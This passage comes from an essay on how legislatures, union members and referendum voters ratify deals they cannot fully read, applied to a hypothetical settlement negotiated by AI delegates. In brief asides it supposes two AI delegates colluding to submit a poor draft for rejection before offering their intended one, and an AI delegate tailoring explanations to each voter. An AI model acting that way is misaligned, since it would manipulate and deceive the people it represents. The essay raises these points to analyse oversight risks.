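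Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the legal case. He argued that the treaty's text was ambiguous and that records of the talks showed the Soviet Union had never agreed to ban future technologies. He also claimed at first that the Nixon administration's 1972 Senate testimony supported the new reading. When senators challenged this, he blamed the mistake on young lawyers on his staff.

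He then relied more on another argument, telling a hearing in 1987 that the Senate consents to the treaty that was made, "irrespective of the explanations" it was given. Under this doctrine, a president could tell the Senate that a treaty bans a weapon, get its consent, and later build the weapon if the text allowed it.

*The Treaty Power* (1989) is the fullest account of the dispute, told from the Senate's side by two opponents of the doctrine. Joseph Biden was the senator who proposed the condition that eventually settled the dispute, and John Ritch worked for the Foreign Relations Committee. They call the new reading a sham, which is a reason to treat their judgement of the White House's motives with caution. Their claim about the 1972 testimony has better support. Richard Nixon, whose administration negotiated the treaty, said in 1988 that the Senate had certainly received the narrow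 interpretation, which banned the tests.

The Heritage Foundation's *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, written in January 1988, instead criticised the senators of 1972 for rushing the hearings and paying little or no attention to whether the treaty allowed future systems of this kind. Nixon's recollection is compatible with that complaint, since the administration may have given a clear explanation that few senators examined closely.

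The Senate demanded the negotiating record to check Sofaer's claims. It received hundreds of pages of classified memoranda, which senators could read in a special room in the Capitol. Senator Sam Nunn studied them and concluded that they did not support the new interpretation. Congress then blocked the tests that only the new interpretation would have permitted.

### Tying the text to the explanation

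Senators had a chance to reject the doctrine when Reagan needed their consent to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles. Biden proposed a condition on how the government could interpret the treaty.

The White House replied in March 1988 that an explanation should bind a president only if the Senate had generally understood it, clearly intended it, and relied on it. Biden and Ritch object that almost no explanation could pass all three tests. Senators rarely state their understanding of a point that nobody disputes, so a later president could most easily change the terms that everyone had agreed on.

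The final condition requires the United States to interpret the treaty according to the understanding that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate consented. Under the condition, that understanding is based first on the treaty's text and the Senate's resolution, and then on what the president's representatives told the Senate about the text's meaning and legal effect. It also bars the government from adopting a different interpretation unless the Senate consents to a new treaty or Congress passes a law. If the president and the Senate had no shared understanding on a question, US law decides it.

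The Senate adopted the condition by 72 votes to 27 on 26 May 1988. It then voted 67 to 30 against an amendment that would have added the White House's three tests, and consented to the treaty on 27 May by 93 to 5. Reagan ratified the treaty but wrote that a condition could not change how the Constitution divides power. The Bush and Clinton administrations later accepted the principles behind the condition. From mid-1997 until at least the end of 2000, the Senate included the condition in its consent to every treaty it considered, according to the 2001 study by the Congressional Research Service.

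The Foreign Relations Committee had received explanations of several disputed points in the INF Treaty, including the definition of a weapon-delivery vehicle and the rules for testing sea-launched cruise missiles. Without the general condition, some members would have wanted a separate condition on each point. The Preservers could similarly use one general condition to protect themselves on the points they had asked about, instead of drafting a reservation for every clause.

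However, the text comes before the explanation in the order of sources. Suppose the Preservers' delegate assures them that clause 12 keeps all mines out of the north. If the settlement banned "permanent structures" there without defining them, the condition would hold the Preservers' own government to that assurance. But clause 871 classes automated mines as temporary. Read together, the clauses leave little ambiguity, so the text would probably prevail over what the voters were told. To protect voters who had overlooked clause 871, the condition would have to let the explanation override the text.

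The condition is also limited to the text's meaning and legal effect, so it doesn't cover forecasts. If a delegate says the pumping in clause 305 will leave the wetlands unharmed, and they dry out anyway, nobody has reinterpreted the clause. To guard against this, the Preservers would need a separate term that reduced the pumping if the water fell below a certain level.

### The other side's copy

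The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty* reported that Senator Arlen Specter, a Republican, warned that the condition would create a "doctrine of two treaties", in which a president might agree to one version with a foreign power and another with the Senate. Other Republicans had pointed out in February, according to an earlier Los Angeles Times report (1988), that the Senate's unilateral declarations did not bind the Soviet Union. The United States could therefore be held to a stricter reading than its rival.

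Biden and Ritch answer that nobody had produced a real example of this problem, and that the ABM dispute was the reverse, because Washington wanted the looser reading. The Foreign Relations Committee said the United States could withdraw from the treaty if a conflict arose and talks failed. The United States later withdrew from both treaties. The ABM Treaty ended in 2002 and, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty*, the INF Treaty ended in August 2019.

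That answer would not help the Preservers, who cannot withdraw from an irreversible settlement. If their condition binds only their own government, the Expanders can still build mines under clause 871. An agreed explanation would have to bind both communities, so the Expanders must accept it before the settlement takes effect. In the committee's scheme for SALT II, it would belong with the conditions that needed the other side's explicit agreement.

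The wording of a safeguard can have unexpected uses. In 1996, the Clinton administration wanted to change a treaty on conventional forces in Europe by majority votes in both houses of Congress. Government lawyers cited the INF condition, which allowed a new interpretation through "the enactment of a statute". Senators had approved those words to restrain the president, but the lawyers used them to avoid the two-thirds vote. The administration eventually sought the Senate's consent, and in 1997 the Senate added a sentence to rule out that argument.

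### Agreements that avoid the Senate

Presidents can also make executive agreements, which never go to the Senate as treaties. Some rest on a law passed by Congress, some on an earlier treaty, and some on the president's own constitutional powers. Executive agreements bind the United States under international law, as the U.S. Senate's *How to . . . research treaties* explains, so other countries may not care about the difference.

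An executive agreement can put an unapproved treaty into practice. The United States and Cuba signed a treaty on their sea boundary in December 1977, with a provision to apply it temporarily from the following month. The Senate never finished considering the treaty, but the two governments kept extending the temporary arrangement, and it was still in effect twenty years later.

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 in response to secret agreements, including some on military bases. The act requires the State Department to send Congress the texts of agreements made without Senate approval. *International Commitments* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department reported 311 agreements and significant non-binding commitments between October 2023 and March 2025, nearly a third of them late. Congress learned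 of one agreement about five months after it was concluded. Reporting lets legislators object to an agreement, but it may already be in force by the time they learn of it.

The settlement could contain a similar bypass. If it lets the delegates agree on "technical protocols" without a ratification vote, they could move the difficult terms into those protocols, and the ratifiers would approve only the rest. Such bypasses are still in dispute in Washington. The AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) page lists a bill, introduced in January, that would require the Senate's consent before the United States joins any international climate agreement.

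### Why legislatures accept package votes

Congress has sometimes given up its power to amend. Under the fast-track procedure, which began with the Trade Act of 1974, the president submits a trade agreement with a bill to implement it. Each house votes on the bill by a deadline, with limited debate and no amendments, and a simple majority is enough. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993.

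Supporters of a vote without amendments give two main reasons. A foreign government will hold back its best offer if it expects Congress to demand more after the talks. And if legislators could amend the deal, each would try to protect the industries in her own district, and together their changes would undo the bargain. In return for giving up amendments, Congress sets objectives before the talks, requires consultation during them, and has members attend as advisers. Critics reply that objectives such as "open foreign markets" are too broad to control the details, and that consultation may come too late to change them.

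AI delegates would weaken part of this case. Human trade talks take years to reconvene, but two AI systems might renegotiate a clause in minutes and recalculate the rest of the bargain. Ratifiers could still make endless demands, and they would have to check the new text after every revision.

Britain's Parliament had far less time to prepare for a package vote. British and EU negotiators finished their trade agreement on 24 December 2020, and the British government published the text of over 1,200 pages two days later. Both houses debated and passed the implementing law on 30 December, with the Commons voting 521 to 73. Members could debate the bill but could not change the agreement. The law set aside the usual rule that gives Parliament 21 sitting days to object to a treaty before ratification.

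At two minutes a page, the agreement would have taken about 40 hours to read, or ten hours a day from publication to the vote. Members knew the broad outline after years of argument about Brexit. But existing trade arrangements were due to end the next night, and the opposition leader, Keir Starmer, backed what he called a thin deal because the alternative was no deal. As a check on individual terms, the vote was close to a formality, since finding a serious flaw in the fishing terms, for example, would hardly have changed the result.

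The European Parliament took longer, giving its consent in late April 2021, after the agreement had applied provisionally since 1 January. This avoided a sudden break in trade, but rejection would by then have meant undoing an agreement already in use. Provisional application suits tariffs, which governments can restore, but it would be a poor way to test permission to clear an ancient forest, because the loss could not be reversed.

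### What survives when the drafter is an AI

Like senators, the Preservers could hire staff, such as hydrologists and lawyers, to study the settlement, and they could run a second AI system to search it for traps. But Senate staff examine the work of diplomats who are roughly as capable as they are. When the drafter is far more capable, a specialist may understand every passage she chooses to examine and still miss the ones that matter.

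Hearings might be easier to hold with an AI delegate, which could answer every Preserver at any hour, whereas only a few senators can question a diplomat at a time. However, the INF condition depends on explanations given to the Senate as a body. If the delegate tailors each answer to the voter who asks, thousands of Preservers could approve the same settlement but each understand it differently. The Preservers would have to decide beforehand which explanations count. The Foreign Relations Committee gave substantial weight to formal documents and to the prepared testimony of senior officials, and said that a rule of reason should apply when statements conflicted.

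Senators also had human witnesses who could contradict the official account. Gerard Smith, the chief ABM negotiator, and other members of his team testified for the original interpretation. The notable exception was Paul Nitze, who was then working for Reagan and changed his position in October 1985. William Sims, a lawyer in the legal adviser's office, resigned over the reinterpretation and testified before the Senate. Copies of one AI model could not provide the same check, because a fault in the model could affect every copy's answer.

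AI delegates could keep better records than diplomats do. Seventeen months after the new ABM interpretation became public, boxes of documents from the talks were still arriving at Sofaer's office from storage. AI systems could save every draft and message, so a Preserver could see who proposed clause 730 and what was traded for it. But the log might be much longer than the settlement, and she would probably need another AI system to search it. The Foreign Relations Committee opposed routine Senate access to negotiating records, partly because negotiators might become less candid. The Preservers would have a similar reason for caution because a published log could show the Expanders the worst terms the Preservers' delegate had been willing to accept.

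How long ratifiers can take to review a deal depends less on who drafted it than on what happens until they approve it. The Senate could leave the Genocide Convention waiting for 37 years because delay did not force the United States to accept it. The Preservers could spend two years reviewing 1,000 clauses only if the Expanders stopped claiming new valleys during the review.

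## Union contract votes: rejection and renegotiation

Union members usually vote on a deal when their old contract is about to expire or a strike is costing them wages, so they rarely have years to consider it. They reject deals more often than senators reject treaties, and many later accept a better one.

### From the bargaining table to the ballot

A union's bargaining committee, which usually includes officials and some of the workers, negotiates with the employer. If the two sides settle on terms, they announce a tentative agreement. The committee normally recommends it, the union sends members a summary or the full text, and officials explain it at meetings. Members then vote in person, by post or online, usually on the whole package.

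The timetable for a contract vote can be tight. In *Patrick v. McCarthy* (1990), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described a Teamsters union vote on a contract for 140,000 employees of the parcel company UPS. Union leaders showed the company's offer to local representatives on 26 June, and the locals held meetings that weekend. Ballots were to go out on 9 July and come back by 30 July, a day before the old contract expired. UPS then made a new offer on 5 July, after the main meetings. The leaders recommended rejection, so members were voting on an employer's offer that their own officials had not endorsed.

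A no vote does not automatically start a strike. In 1990, the Teamsters' negotiators could have called a strike when the contract expired or resumed negotiations. Sometimes the government removes that choice by imposing a contract. When US railway workers voted on a deal in 2022, Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, reported that Congress might impose a presidential board's recommendations, which lacked some of the deal's terms on sick days and attendance. In December, Congress instead imposed the negotiated deal on every rail union, including four whose members had rejected it.

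### Where the right to vote comes from

No federal law requires private-sector unions to put contracts to a vote. If members have a right to vote, it usually comes from the union's constitution. *Landrum-Griffin Act at 50*, an article in New Politics, reports that in 1977 the president of an electricians' union ruled that members in Alaska had no right to vote on their contract, and that the members sued him and lost.

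An employer cannot force a vote on the union either. In *Labor Board v. Borg-Warner Corp* (1958), a company refused to sign any contract unless the union agreed to hold a secret ballot of all employees, union and non-union, on the company's last offer before any strike. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the company could not insist on this clause because it dealt with how employees make decisions among themselves and would have weakened the union as their representative. Under a similar rule, the Expanders could not demand a Preserver referendum in the hope that voters would be easier to satisfy than their delegate.

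In 1947, Congress told the new federal mediation service to encourage votes on employers' last offers, because many people thought workers were more reasonable than union leaders. Twenty years later, the service's director, William Simkin, reported in *Refusals to Ratify Contracts* (1967) that union members were often rejecting deals their own leaders had accepted.

The Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959 gives every union member an equal right to vote in the union's elections and referendums, subject to reasonable rules. It does not create a right to ratify contracts, but it limits a union's power to let some members vote and not others. According to Quimbee's summary of *American Postal Workers Union, Headquarters Local 6885 v. American Postal Workers Union*, the national union's constitution let employees ratify their agreement, but the union refused a vote to some smaller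 groups of postal employees it later came to represent. In 1981, a federal appeals court held that this violated their equal rights.

### What makes a vote meaningful

Federal judges have interpreted the equal right to vote as a right to a "meaningful vote", which union officials can violate by circulating inadequate or misleading information. In *Bauman v. Presser* (1984), a case about an earlier UPS contract, the court said members should have "ample opportunity to discuss and debate all aspects of the contract". *Know Your History To Make More History*, by the reform group Teamsters for a Democratic Union, recounts that the resulting injunction stopped the vote and forced the union to hold a new one on fair terms.

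In 1990, members of that group asked to see the whole UPS contract, a national agreement with about thirty supplements for particular regions or jobs. The union planned to send each member only the national agreement and the supplements that applied to him, and argued that members never cared about the others. In *Patrick v. McCarthy*, the court ordered the union to give both of the company's offers, with every supplement, to representatives of the members who had sued. It reasoned that a single vote would accept or reject all the supplements together, and that concessions in one region could help a worker judge the terms in his own. The union did not have to mail every supplement to 140,000 people, but the representatives could now study them and warn other members.

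In *Zamora v. Local Hotel Employees and Restaurant Employees International Union* (1987), the Ninth Circuit required a Los Angeles union to provide a translator at its monthly meetings. Of the union's members, 48 percent understood only Spanish. The union already translated its contracts and ratification meetings, but it held its monthly meetings mostly in English because the members who attended had voted against translation. The court reasoned that members who could not follow the discussion could not take part or make informed voting decisions, and that a majority could not vote away a right Congress had given to all members. Judge Farris dissented, arguing that the act stopped officials from interfering with members' participation but did not make a union pay for help in participating.

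The Preservers would want the majority's view if they needed a hydrologist to explain clause 305. But a translator can restate the clause in Spanish much more reliably than a hydrologist can forecast the effects of eighty years of pumping.

Other decisions required less of unions. In *Carothers v. Presser* (1987), a federal appeals court said judges must enforce the specific rights in the act and could not add procedures they thought necessary for a "fully informed vote". In a 2019 case discussed by Smoger (2023) in the *Iowa Law Review*, a member named Nagel sued his union. The court read the act as protecting members only against discriminatory application of union rules, which Nagel had not alleged. Under that reading, a union might be able to withhold information from all its members equally without violating the act.

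### How often members say no

Simkin's figures cover only disputes in which a federal mediator sat at the bargaining table, so they describe the hardest negotiations. He stressed that the rejection rate for all negotiations would be much lower. In the mediated disputes, union members rejected at least one tentative agreement in 8.7 percent of cases in fiscal year 1964, 10.0 percent in 1965, 11.7 percent in 1966 and 14.2 percent in 1967.

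There seems to be no comparable figure for recent years. Jacobin's *What to Do When Your Union Contract Is Voted Down* (2026) describes executives at a December 2022 meeting complaining that members kept rejecting deals, sometimes several times. This is an anecdote, and news reports favour dramatic refusals. In July 2025, for example, Bloomberg Law's *United Air Flight Attendants Reject Higher-Paying Contract* (2025) reported that 71 percent of voters had turned down raises of up to 45.6 percent over five years. OPB's *Portland union rejects deal, continuing longest strike in city history* (2026) reported that about 83 percent of a city workers' union voted no in December 2026.

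Simkin also asked mediators what members gained by refusing. In 14 percent of the cases, they later accepted the same agreement. In another 33 percent, they accepted a rearranged package or one that added less than a cent an hour per year. In the remaining 53 percent, they gained more than that, although Simkin thought the true split was closer to even because mediators had recorded some company offers as tentative agreements. Most rejections did not lead to a strike. When a strike followed or continued, members who gained little or nothing stayed out for an average of 19 extra days.

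A better second offer does not prove that the rejection produced it. Some employers held something back from the first offer because they feared a rejection. More rarely, union leaders and managers designed a tentative agreement to fail so that they could get the rejection over with before bargaining seriously. Two AI delegates that predicted votes well could likewise submit a poor draft, let the Preservers reject it, and then offer the draft they had intended all along.

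### Three votes at Boeing

In September 2024, leaders of the machinists' union at Boeing's factories in the Pacific Northwest recommended a contract, but members overwhelmingly rejected it and about 33,000 workers went on strike. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing CEO's Effort to Rebuild Planemaker Suffers Strike Setback* (2024) reported that members rejected a second offer in October. They approved a third in November, after union leaders warned that the next one might be worse.

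| Vote in 2024 | Pay rise over four years | Bonus for ratifying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | 25 percent | $3,000 | 94 percent no |
| 23 October | 35 percent | $7,000 | 64 percent no |
| 4 November | 38 percent | $12,000 | 59 percent yes |

The Boeing strike lasted about seven weeks, which cost a worker roughly 13 percent of a year's pay. The total raise in the final contract was 13 percentage points higher than in the first offer. Once the full raise took effect, a worker could recover the lost wages in about a year, even without the larger bonus. In Romer and Rosenthal's basic model, a no vote leaves voters with the fallback, but at Boeing it led to another offer.

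Members also wanted their traditional pension back, but none of the offers they voted on restored it. They had agreed to give it up in January 2014, by 51 percent to 49, in a contract extension that ran until 2024. Workers hired after 2014 had never voted on the loss. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Workers' Deal Rejection Banks on Longshot Pension Return* (2024) noted that two rounds of talks had produced only better contributions to individual retirement accounts.

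Members can also vote for their own terms, but the vote does not bind the employer. In September 2025, striking Boeing workers in the St. Louis area approved a contract that their union had written without consulting the company. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Blasts Union Offer After Striking Workers Approved Terms* (2025) reported that Boeing refused to consider the contract.

### How a majority lost at UPS

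In October 2018, UPS workers in the Teamsters voted against a national contract by about 54 percent to 46. The contract took effect anyway because the union's constitution required two thirds of the votes to reject a final offer when turnout was below half, and only about 44 percent of eligible members had voted.

Out of every 100 eligible members, about 24 voted no, 20 voted yes, and 56 did not vote. If six more had voted, three on each side, the extra yes votes would have helped defeat the contract by raising turnout to half, at which point a simple majority would have been enough to reject it. The vote would have been 27 to 23 against.

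The Teamsters rule was meant to keep a minority of members from rejecting a final offer and risking a national strike. But it also meant that not voting helped the deal pass. Delegates to the union's 2021 convention abolished the rule, and members voted on the next contract in 2023. If the Preservers adopted the old rule, their non-voters could help approve a settlement that nobody could reopen.

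### Voting before the full text is out

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached a tentative agreement with film studios on 8 November 2023, after a strike of nearly four months. Voting opened on 14 November and closed on 5 December. Members had a summary from the start, but the union published the full text only after voting had begun, so the earliest voters had only the summary. About 78 percent of voters approved the deal, with turnout of about 27 percent.

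A pay rise can be summarized accurately in one line. A summary is less useful for rules on digital copies of actors, which were among the most disputed terms in 2023, because an actor's protection depends on definitions and exceptions. Still, publishing the full text late does not show that the result was wrong. Members who disliked the summary could vote no, and those who wanted to read the contract could wait until December.

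Union members who read the full text of a contract may still have to guess how later disputes over its main terms would turn out. The union's 2026 contract lets studios use AI-generated performers only if they add "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported that the two sides had not defined the phrase. According to the Associated Press' *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026), union leaders say this and other provisions will keep the use of such performers minimal. The contract passed with 91.42 percent in favour on a turnout of 19.25 percent, so fewer than 18 percent of eligible members voted for it.

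### A vote the bargaining committee opposed

In February 2026, about 4,200 nurses were on strike at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system. According to CBS News, the hospital accepted a mediators' proposal that would raise pay by 12 percent over three years. Leaders of the New York State Nurses Association endorsed it and called a vote. But Healthbeat's *NewYork-Presbyterian nurses reject contract by overwhelming margin* (2026) reported that the nurses' executive committee, whose members took part in the negotiations, believed the deal did not meet their needs. In Documented's *Stabbed us in the back*, committee members said they had ten minutes' notice before the union emailed members about the vote.

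The union's president defended the decision in the West Side Spirit's *New York-Presbyterian Nurses Still on Strike*, saying that all striking nurses deserved to see the details and vote. This argument has some merit, because a committee that can block a vote can also keep members from a deal they would accept. The nurses objected that their leaders were using the ballot to bypass the people who knew the talks best. Labor Notes' *Striking Nurses Reach Tentative Deal at Manhattan's Richest Hospital Complex* reports that 2,500 nurses attended an online meeting after learning of the vote.

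The World Socialist Web Site's *NewYork-Presbyterian nurses defeat strong-arming by NYSNA bureaucracy, continue strike* (2026), which is openly hostile to the union's leaders, gives the count as 3,099 against the deal and 867 in favour. Turnout was about 94 percent, and 78 percent of voters rejected the deal. The Amsterdam News reported that many nurses thought it did too little about staffing. At the other striking hospitals, between 86 and 96 percent approved their own agreements. Ten days later, 93 percent of NewYork-Presbyterian voters accepted a second agreement, according to NYSNA's *After 41 days historic nurse strike ends*.

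Nurses had about a day to judge the first proposal, but colleagues who had followed the negotiations could tell them what was missing. If two AI delegates bargained alone, no Preserver would have that knowledge. The community would need people or a separate AI system to follow the talks, with the right to address voters before the ballot.

### How far the comparison holds

Union members know their own jobs, and often their own household budgets, better than any negotiator does, so they can spot some problems in a deal without a forecast. In November 2026, school support workers in Nova Scotia rejected a deal that their leaders had fully recommended, Global News' *Nova Scotia school support workers reject tentative deal, union weighs next steps* reported. In Global News' *N.S. school support workers' union seeks renewed talks after members reject offer*, a local union president said the deal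 offered only pennies until a small raise on the last day of its four years.

Simkin's survey suggests that members mostly reject contracts over terms like these. He compared the issues that came up in all mediated negotiations with the issues that mediators blamed for rejections:

| Issue | Raised in mediated negotiations | Major cause of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 94 percent | 84 percent |
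| Pensions, insurance and welfare | 63 percent | 17 percent |
| Seniority | 23 percent | 3 percent |
| Grievance procedure and arbitration | 18 percent | 2 percent |

Negotiators may have handled the last two issues well, or members may have cared less about them. But members may also have overlooked terms, such as Clause 730 on survey models, whose effects would appear only in a later dispute.

Workers also feel the results of a contract within months. If the new shifts are unbearable or the raise does not cover the rent, they can complain to their union officials, vote them out, or leave for another employer. The Preservers would not see the effects of clause 305 that soon, and if the settlement covers every valley, they could not escape it by moving.

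The next vote is usually a few years away, although members can also trade an earlier vote for other gains. The studios wanted the actors' 2026 contract to last four years instead of the usual three, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) explains that the union agreed once the employers had made the extra year worthwhile. Boeing's workers gave up their pension, waited ten years for another full contract vote, and then could not win the pension back. They could at least ask for it again and strike over it, which the Preservers could not do under an irreversible settlement.

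## How voters judge deals they have not read

Most Preservers, like the actors who voted before their union published the full contract, would probably judge the settlement without reading it. Their votes would depend largely on how they react to a text they do not understand and on whose advice they follow.

### Contracts that almost nobody opens

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the software licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

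The study tested an argument that a few careful buyers protect everyone else, because a seller that cannot tell who reads the contract has to offer all its customers decent terms or lose the readers. In an earlier working paper of the same title, with a smaller sample, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) estimated that adding one buyer-friendly term, a promise of maintenance and support, would cost a seller more than losing every customer who reads the contract.

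At the same reading rate, between 1,000 and 2,000 people in a community of a million Preservers would open the settlement. That might be enough readers to find the groundwater problem in clause 305. But while a seller loses a sale if a buyer dislikes the contract, a Preserver who dislikes the settlement has only one vote in a million. She can protect the others only if she warns them and they believe her.

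Making a settlement's text easier to find may not help voters much. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were equally likely to buy however one-sided the terms were.

A contract can contain an outrageous term and still get almost everyone's agreement. In *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Sovern, in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, reports that the participants were undergraduates and quotes a clause under which users "immediately assign their first-born child" to the network. Another clause allowed NameDrop to share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency.

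In a study by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, about 74 percent of participants skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. Everyone saw the terms of service, but spent an average of 51 seconds on them. International Business Times' *Social media users found signing without reading fine print* gives their length as 4,316 words, which would take about 17 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The study reports that 93 percent accepted the terms and 98 percent missed the clauses about children and data. At most 2 percent noticed those clauses, so most of the 7 percent who declined must have had some other reason.

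Older people were only slightly more cautious. In a follow-up with 500 adults aged 50 and over, 83 percent accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or other spare organ (Public Citizen, *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*).

These figures may understate the care people would take over an important vote. A student can assume that no court would let a website take her child, and she can close her account if the service disappoints her. Even software shoppers read a little more when reading seemed more worthwhile. Bakos and colleagues found that they more often opened the licences of small companies and of free software, which they may have had more reason to distrust. They also cite a survey of 92 law students in which only 4 percent said they generally read online contracts, but almost 60 percent said the seller, the price or the type of term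 could prompt them to.

A referendum brings debates, news coverage and opponents who search the text for problems. But a single ballot almost never decides the outcome, whereas a buyer's click decides whether an online contract binds her.

### Refusing an unfamiliar treaty

Voters who do not understand a deal may also reject it. In June 2008, Ireland held a referendum on the Lisbon Treaty, which changed how the European Union makes decisions. Phillips, in *Lack of information was top reason for Lisbon No vote*, described the treaty as 400 pages long. The largest parties supported it, but 53.4 percent of voters voted no, on a turnout of 53.1 percent.

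Eurobarometer's *Post-referendum survey in Ireland* (2008) is based on interviews with 2,000 people in the three days after the vote. About a quarter of No voters said they did not know enough about the treaty and would not vote for something unfamiliar, which was the most common explanation. Millward Brown IMS surveyed 2,101 adults for the Irish government about six weeks after the vote, and 42 percent of No voters cited a lack of knowledge, information or understanding. The two surveys may have grouped answers differently, or weeks of public argument about the result may have affected how people explained their votes.

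On the higher figure, about 22 of every 100 voters rejected the treaty at least partly because they felt they did not know enough. The treaty would have passed if one in six of them had voted yes. On the lower figure, slightly more than a quarter of such voters would have had to switch.

Millward Brown IMS found that 46 percent of those who abstained gave a lack of understanding or knowledge as a reason. Among Yes voters, 22 percent said they had followed advice, most often from the government. No voters were far more likely to believe, wrongly, that the treaty included conscription into a European army. People ratifying a settlement may therefore reject it because of a term it does not contain, or approve it without noticing a term it does.

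Irish No voters may also have thought that refusal carried little risk. Around three quarters of them told Eurobarometer that the result would put Ireland in a strong position to renegotiate. The Preservers would have seen more risk in refusal if they expected a no vote to start a race for territory.

In October 2009, Irish voters approved the same treaty, with 67.1 percent in favour on a turnout of 59 percent (*Analysis of Irish referendum result*, 2009). By then, the government had addressed several of the objections raised in 2008 by securing guarantees on tax, defence, abortion and Ireland's right to nominate a member of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

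It is hard to tell how much of the change came from better understanding. According to The Irish Times' *Economy played key role in treaty vote, poll finds*, pollsters credited more information about the treaty and a stronger Yes campaign. But Ireland's economy had also deteriorated sharply. And 51 percent of Yes voters said they voted yes because EU membership had been good for the country, the most common reason given. Voters could hold that opinion without knowing anything about the treaty's terms.

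Voters who reject a settlement without reading it can stop a harmful one, but they can also stop a good one that is hard to explain. Delegates who expect voters to reject anything unfamiliar have a reason to make the settlement seem familiar, perhaps by simplifying its terms.

### A second text for Colombia

In October 2016, Colombians rejected a peace agreement between their government and the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla group. The war had killed 220,000 people and displaced six million. The American Society of International Law's note *Colombia Rejects Peace Deal with FARC After Plebiscite* (2016) gives the result as 50.2 percent to 49.8. The agreement would have passed if about one voter in 500 had switched from no to yes.

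This vote is weaker evidence than the Irish one that confusion leads voters to reject a deal. The agreement offered amnesty to ordinary guerrillas and lighter sentences to those suspected of war crimes. A voter could understand those terms from a short summary and still find them unacceptable.

The negotiators announced a revised deal on 12 November. President Juan Manuel Santos said it covered 56 of the 57 topics they had discussed, but The Bogotá Post's *2016* noted that core terms, such as the alternative punishments for the rebels, had not changed. According to Colombia Reports, the government merged 13 pages of amendments into the full 310-page agreement instead of publishing them separately, so critics had to examine the whole text again.

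Santos then skipped a second referendum and sent the deal to Congress, where its supporters had a majority. The Senate approved it by 75 votes to 0 on 29 November, and the lower house by 130 to 0 the next day, according to World Book. The votes were unanimous because the main opponents boycotted them. The Economist's *A tumultuous final chapter* called the decision not to hold another referendum pragmatic but said it "comes at a cost".

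The Preservers could likewise vote no, and their leaders could then approve a slightly different settlement without another vote. Even if the Preservers could vote on the revised text, they might struggle to judge the changes. An AI system could list every altered word in seconds, but a new definition in clause 640 might change what clause 12 means without changing its wording.

### Voting like someone who knows more

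The best reply to the objection that voters have not read a deal is that they do not need to if they know who supports it and why. In 1988, Californians voted on five rival insurance reform measures on a ballot of 29 propositions. The insurance industry sponsored two, trial lawyers sponsored another, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed a fourth. The industry's campaign cost $60 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*.

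Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, asked voters what the measures would do and what position the insurance industry took on each. Badly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted much like relatively well-informed ones. A driver who wanted lower premiums could guess that a measure insurers were spending millions to defeat might help her, even if she knew none of its terms.

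For the article's 25th anniversary, jbroad posted a reanalysis of the data online. It compares poorly informed voters with people who knew both the main terms and the industry's position. The table gives the difference between the groups' votes in percentage points, first with Lupia's scoring of knowledge and then with a revised scoring:

| Measure and sponsor | Knew industry's position, original scoring | Did not know it, original scoring | Knew industry's position, revised scoring | Did not know it, revised scoring |
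|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, trial lawyers | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| 101, an insurance executive and a legislator | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| 103, Nader | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| 104, insurance industry | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| 106, insurance industry | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

The original scoring gave people credit for leaving some answers blank, so about half of a simulated group of random guessers would have counted as well informed. Under the revised scoring, which penalises wrong answers, the effect is smaller but remains. The reanalysis has not been peer reviewed, though its main result supports Lupia's.

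Knowing the insurance industry's position was often more useful to voters than knowing the terms. With the original scoring, voters who knew the terms but not the industry's position still differed from the comparison group by 6 to 26 points. According to jbroad, insurers had channelled money through organisations that looked friendly to consumers, so a voter who knew which side the insurers were on had an advantage over one who knew only what the measures would do.

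But the evidence shows only that one group voted like another. The survey tested whether people could match each measure to policies such as discounts for good drivers, not whether they could predict its effect on premiums. If the best-informed Preservers have all missed clause 871, the others can copy their votes perfectly and still give up the north to automated mines.

Shortcuts can also fail. Lupia's earlier paper, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), uses a mathematical model of referendums and finds that uninformed voters get what an informed majority would want only when they can take enough cues from credible participants. Without the right information, rational voters can choose the outcome they like least, and wealthy interests can exploit this.

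Experience with a political system may help voters find good cues. The political scientist Sekhon found that poorly informed citizens vote like better-informed citizens in established democracies, but not in new ones. But no endorser has a record of correctly judging settlements like the Preservers'.

The Expanders' position would also be a poor guide for the Preservers. Insurers and drivers had largely opposed interests, at least over premiums, so each side could treat the other's support for a measure as a reason to be wary of it. In a moral trade, both sides can gain by their own values. The Expanders would support both a good settlement and one that secretly drained the wetlands.

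### When the endorser depends on the drafter

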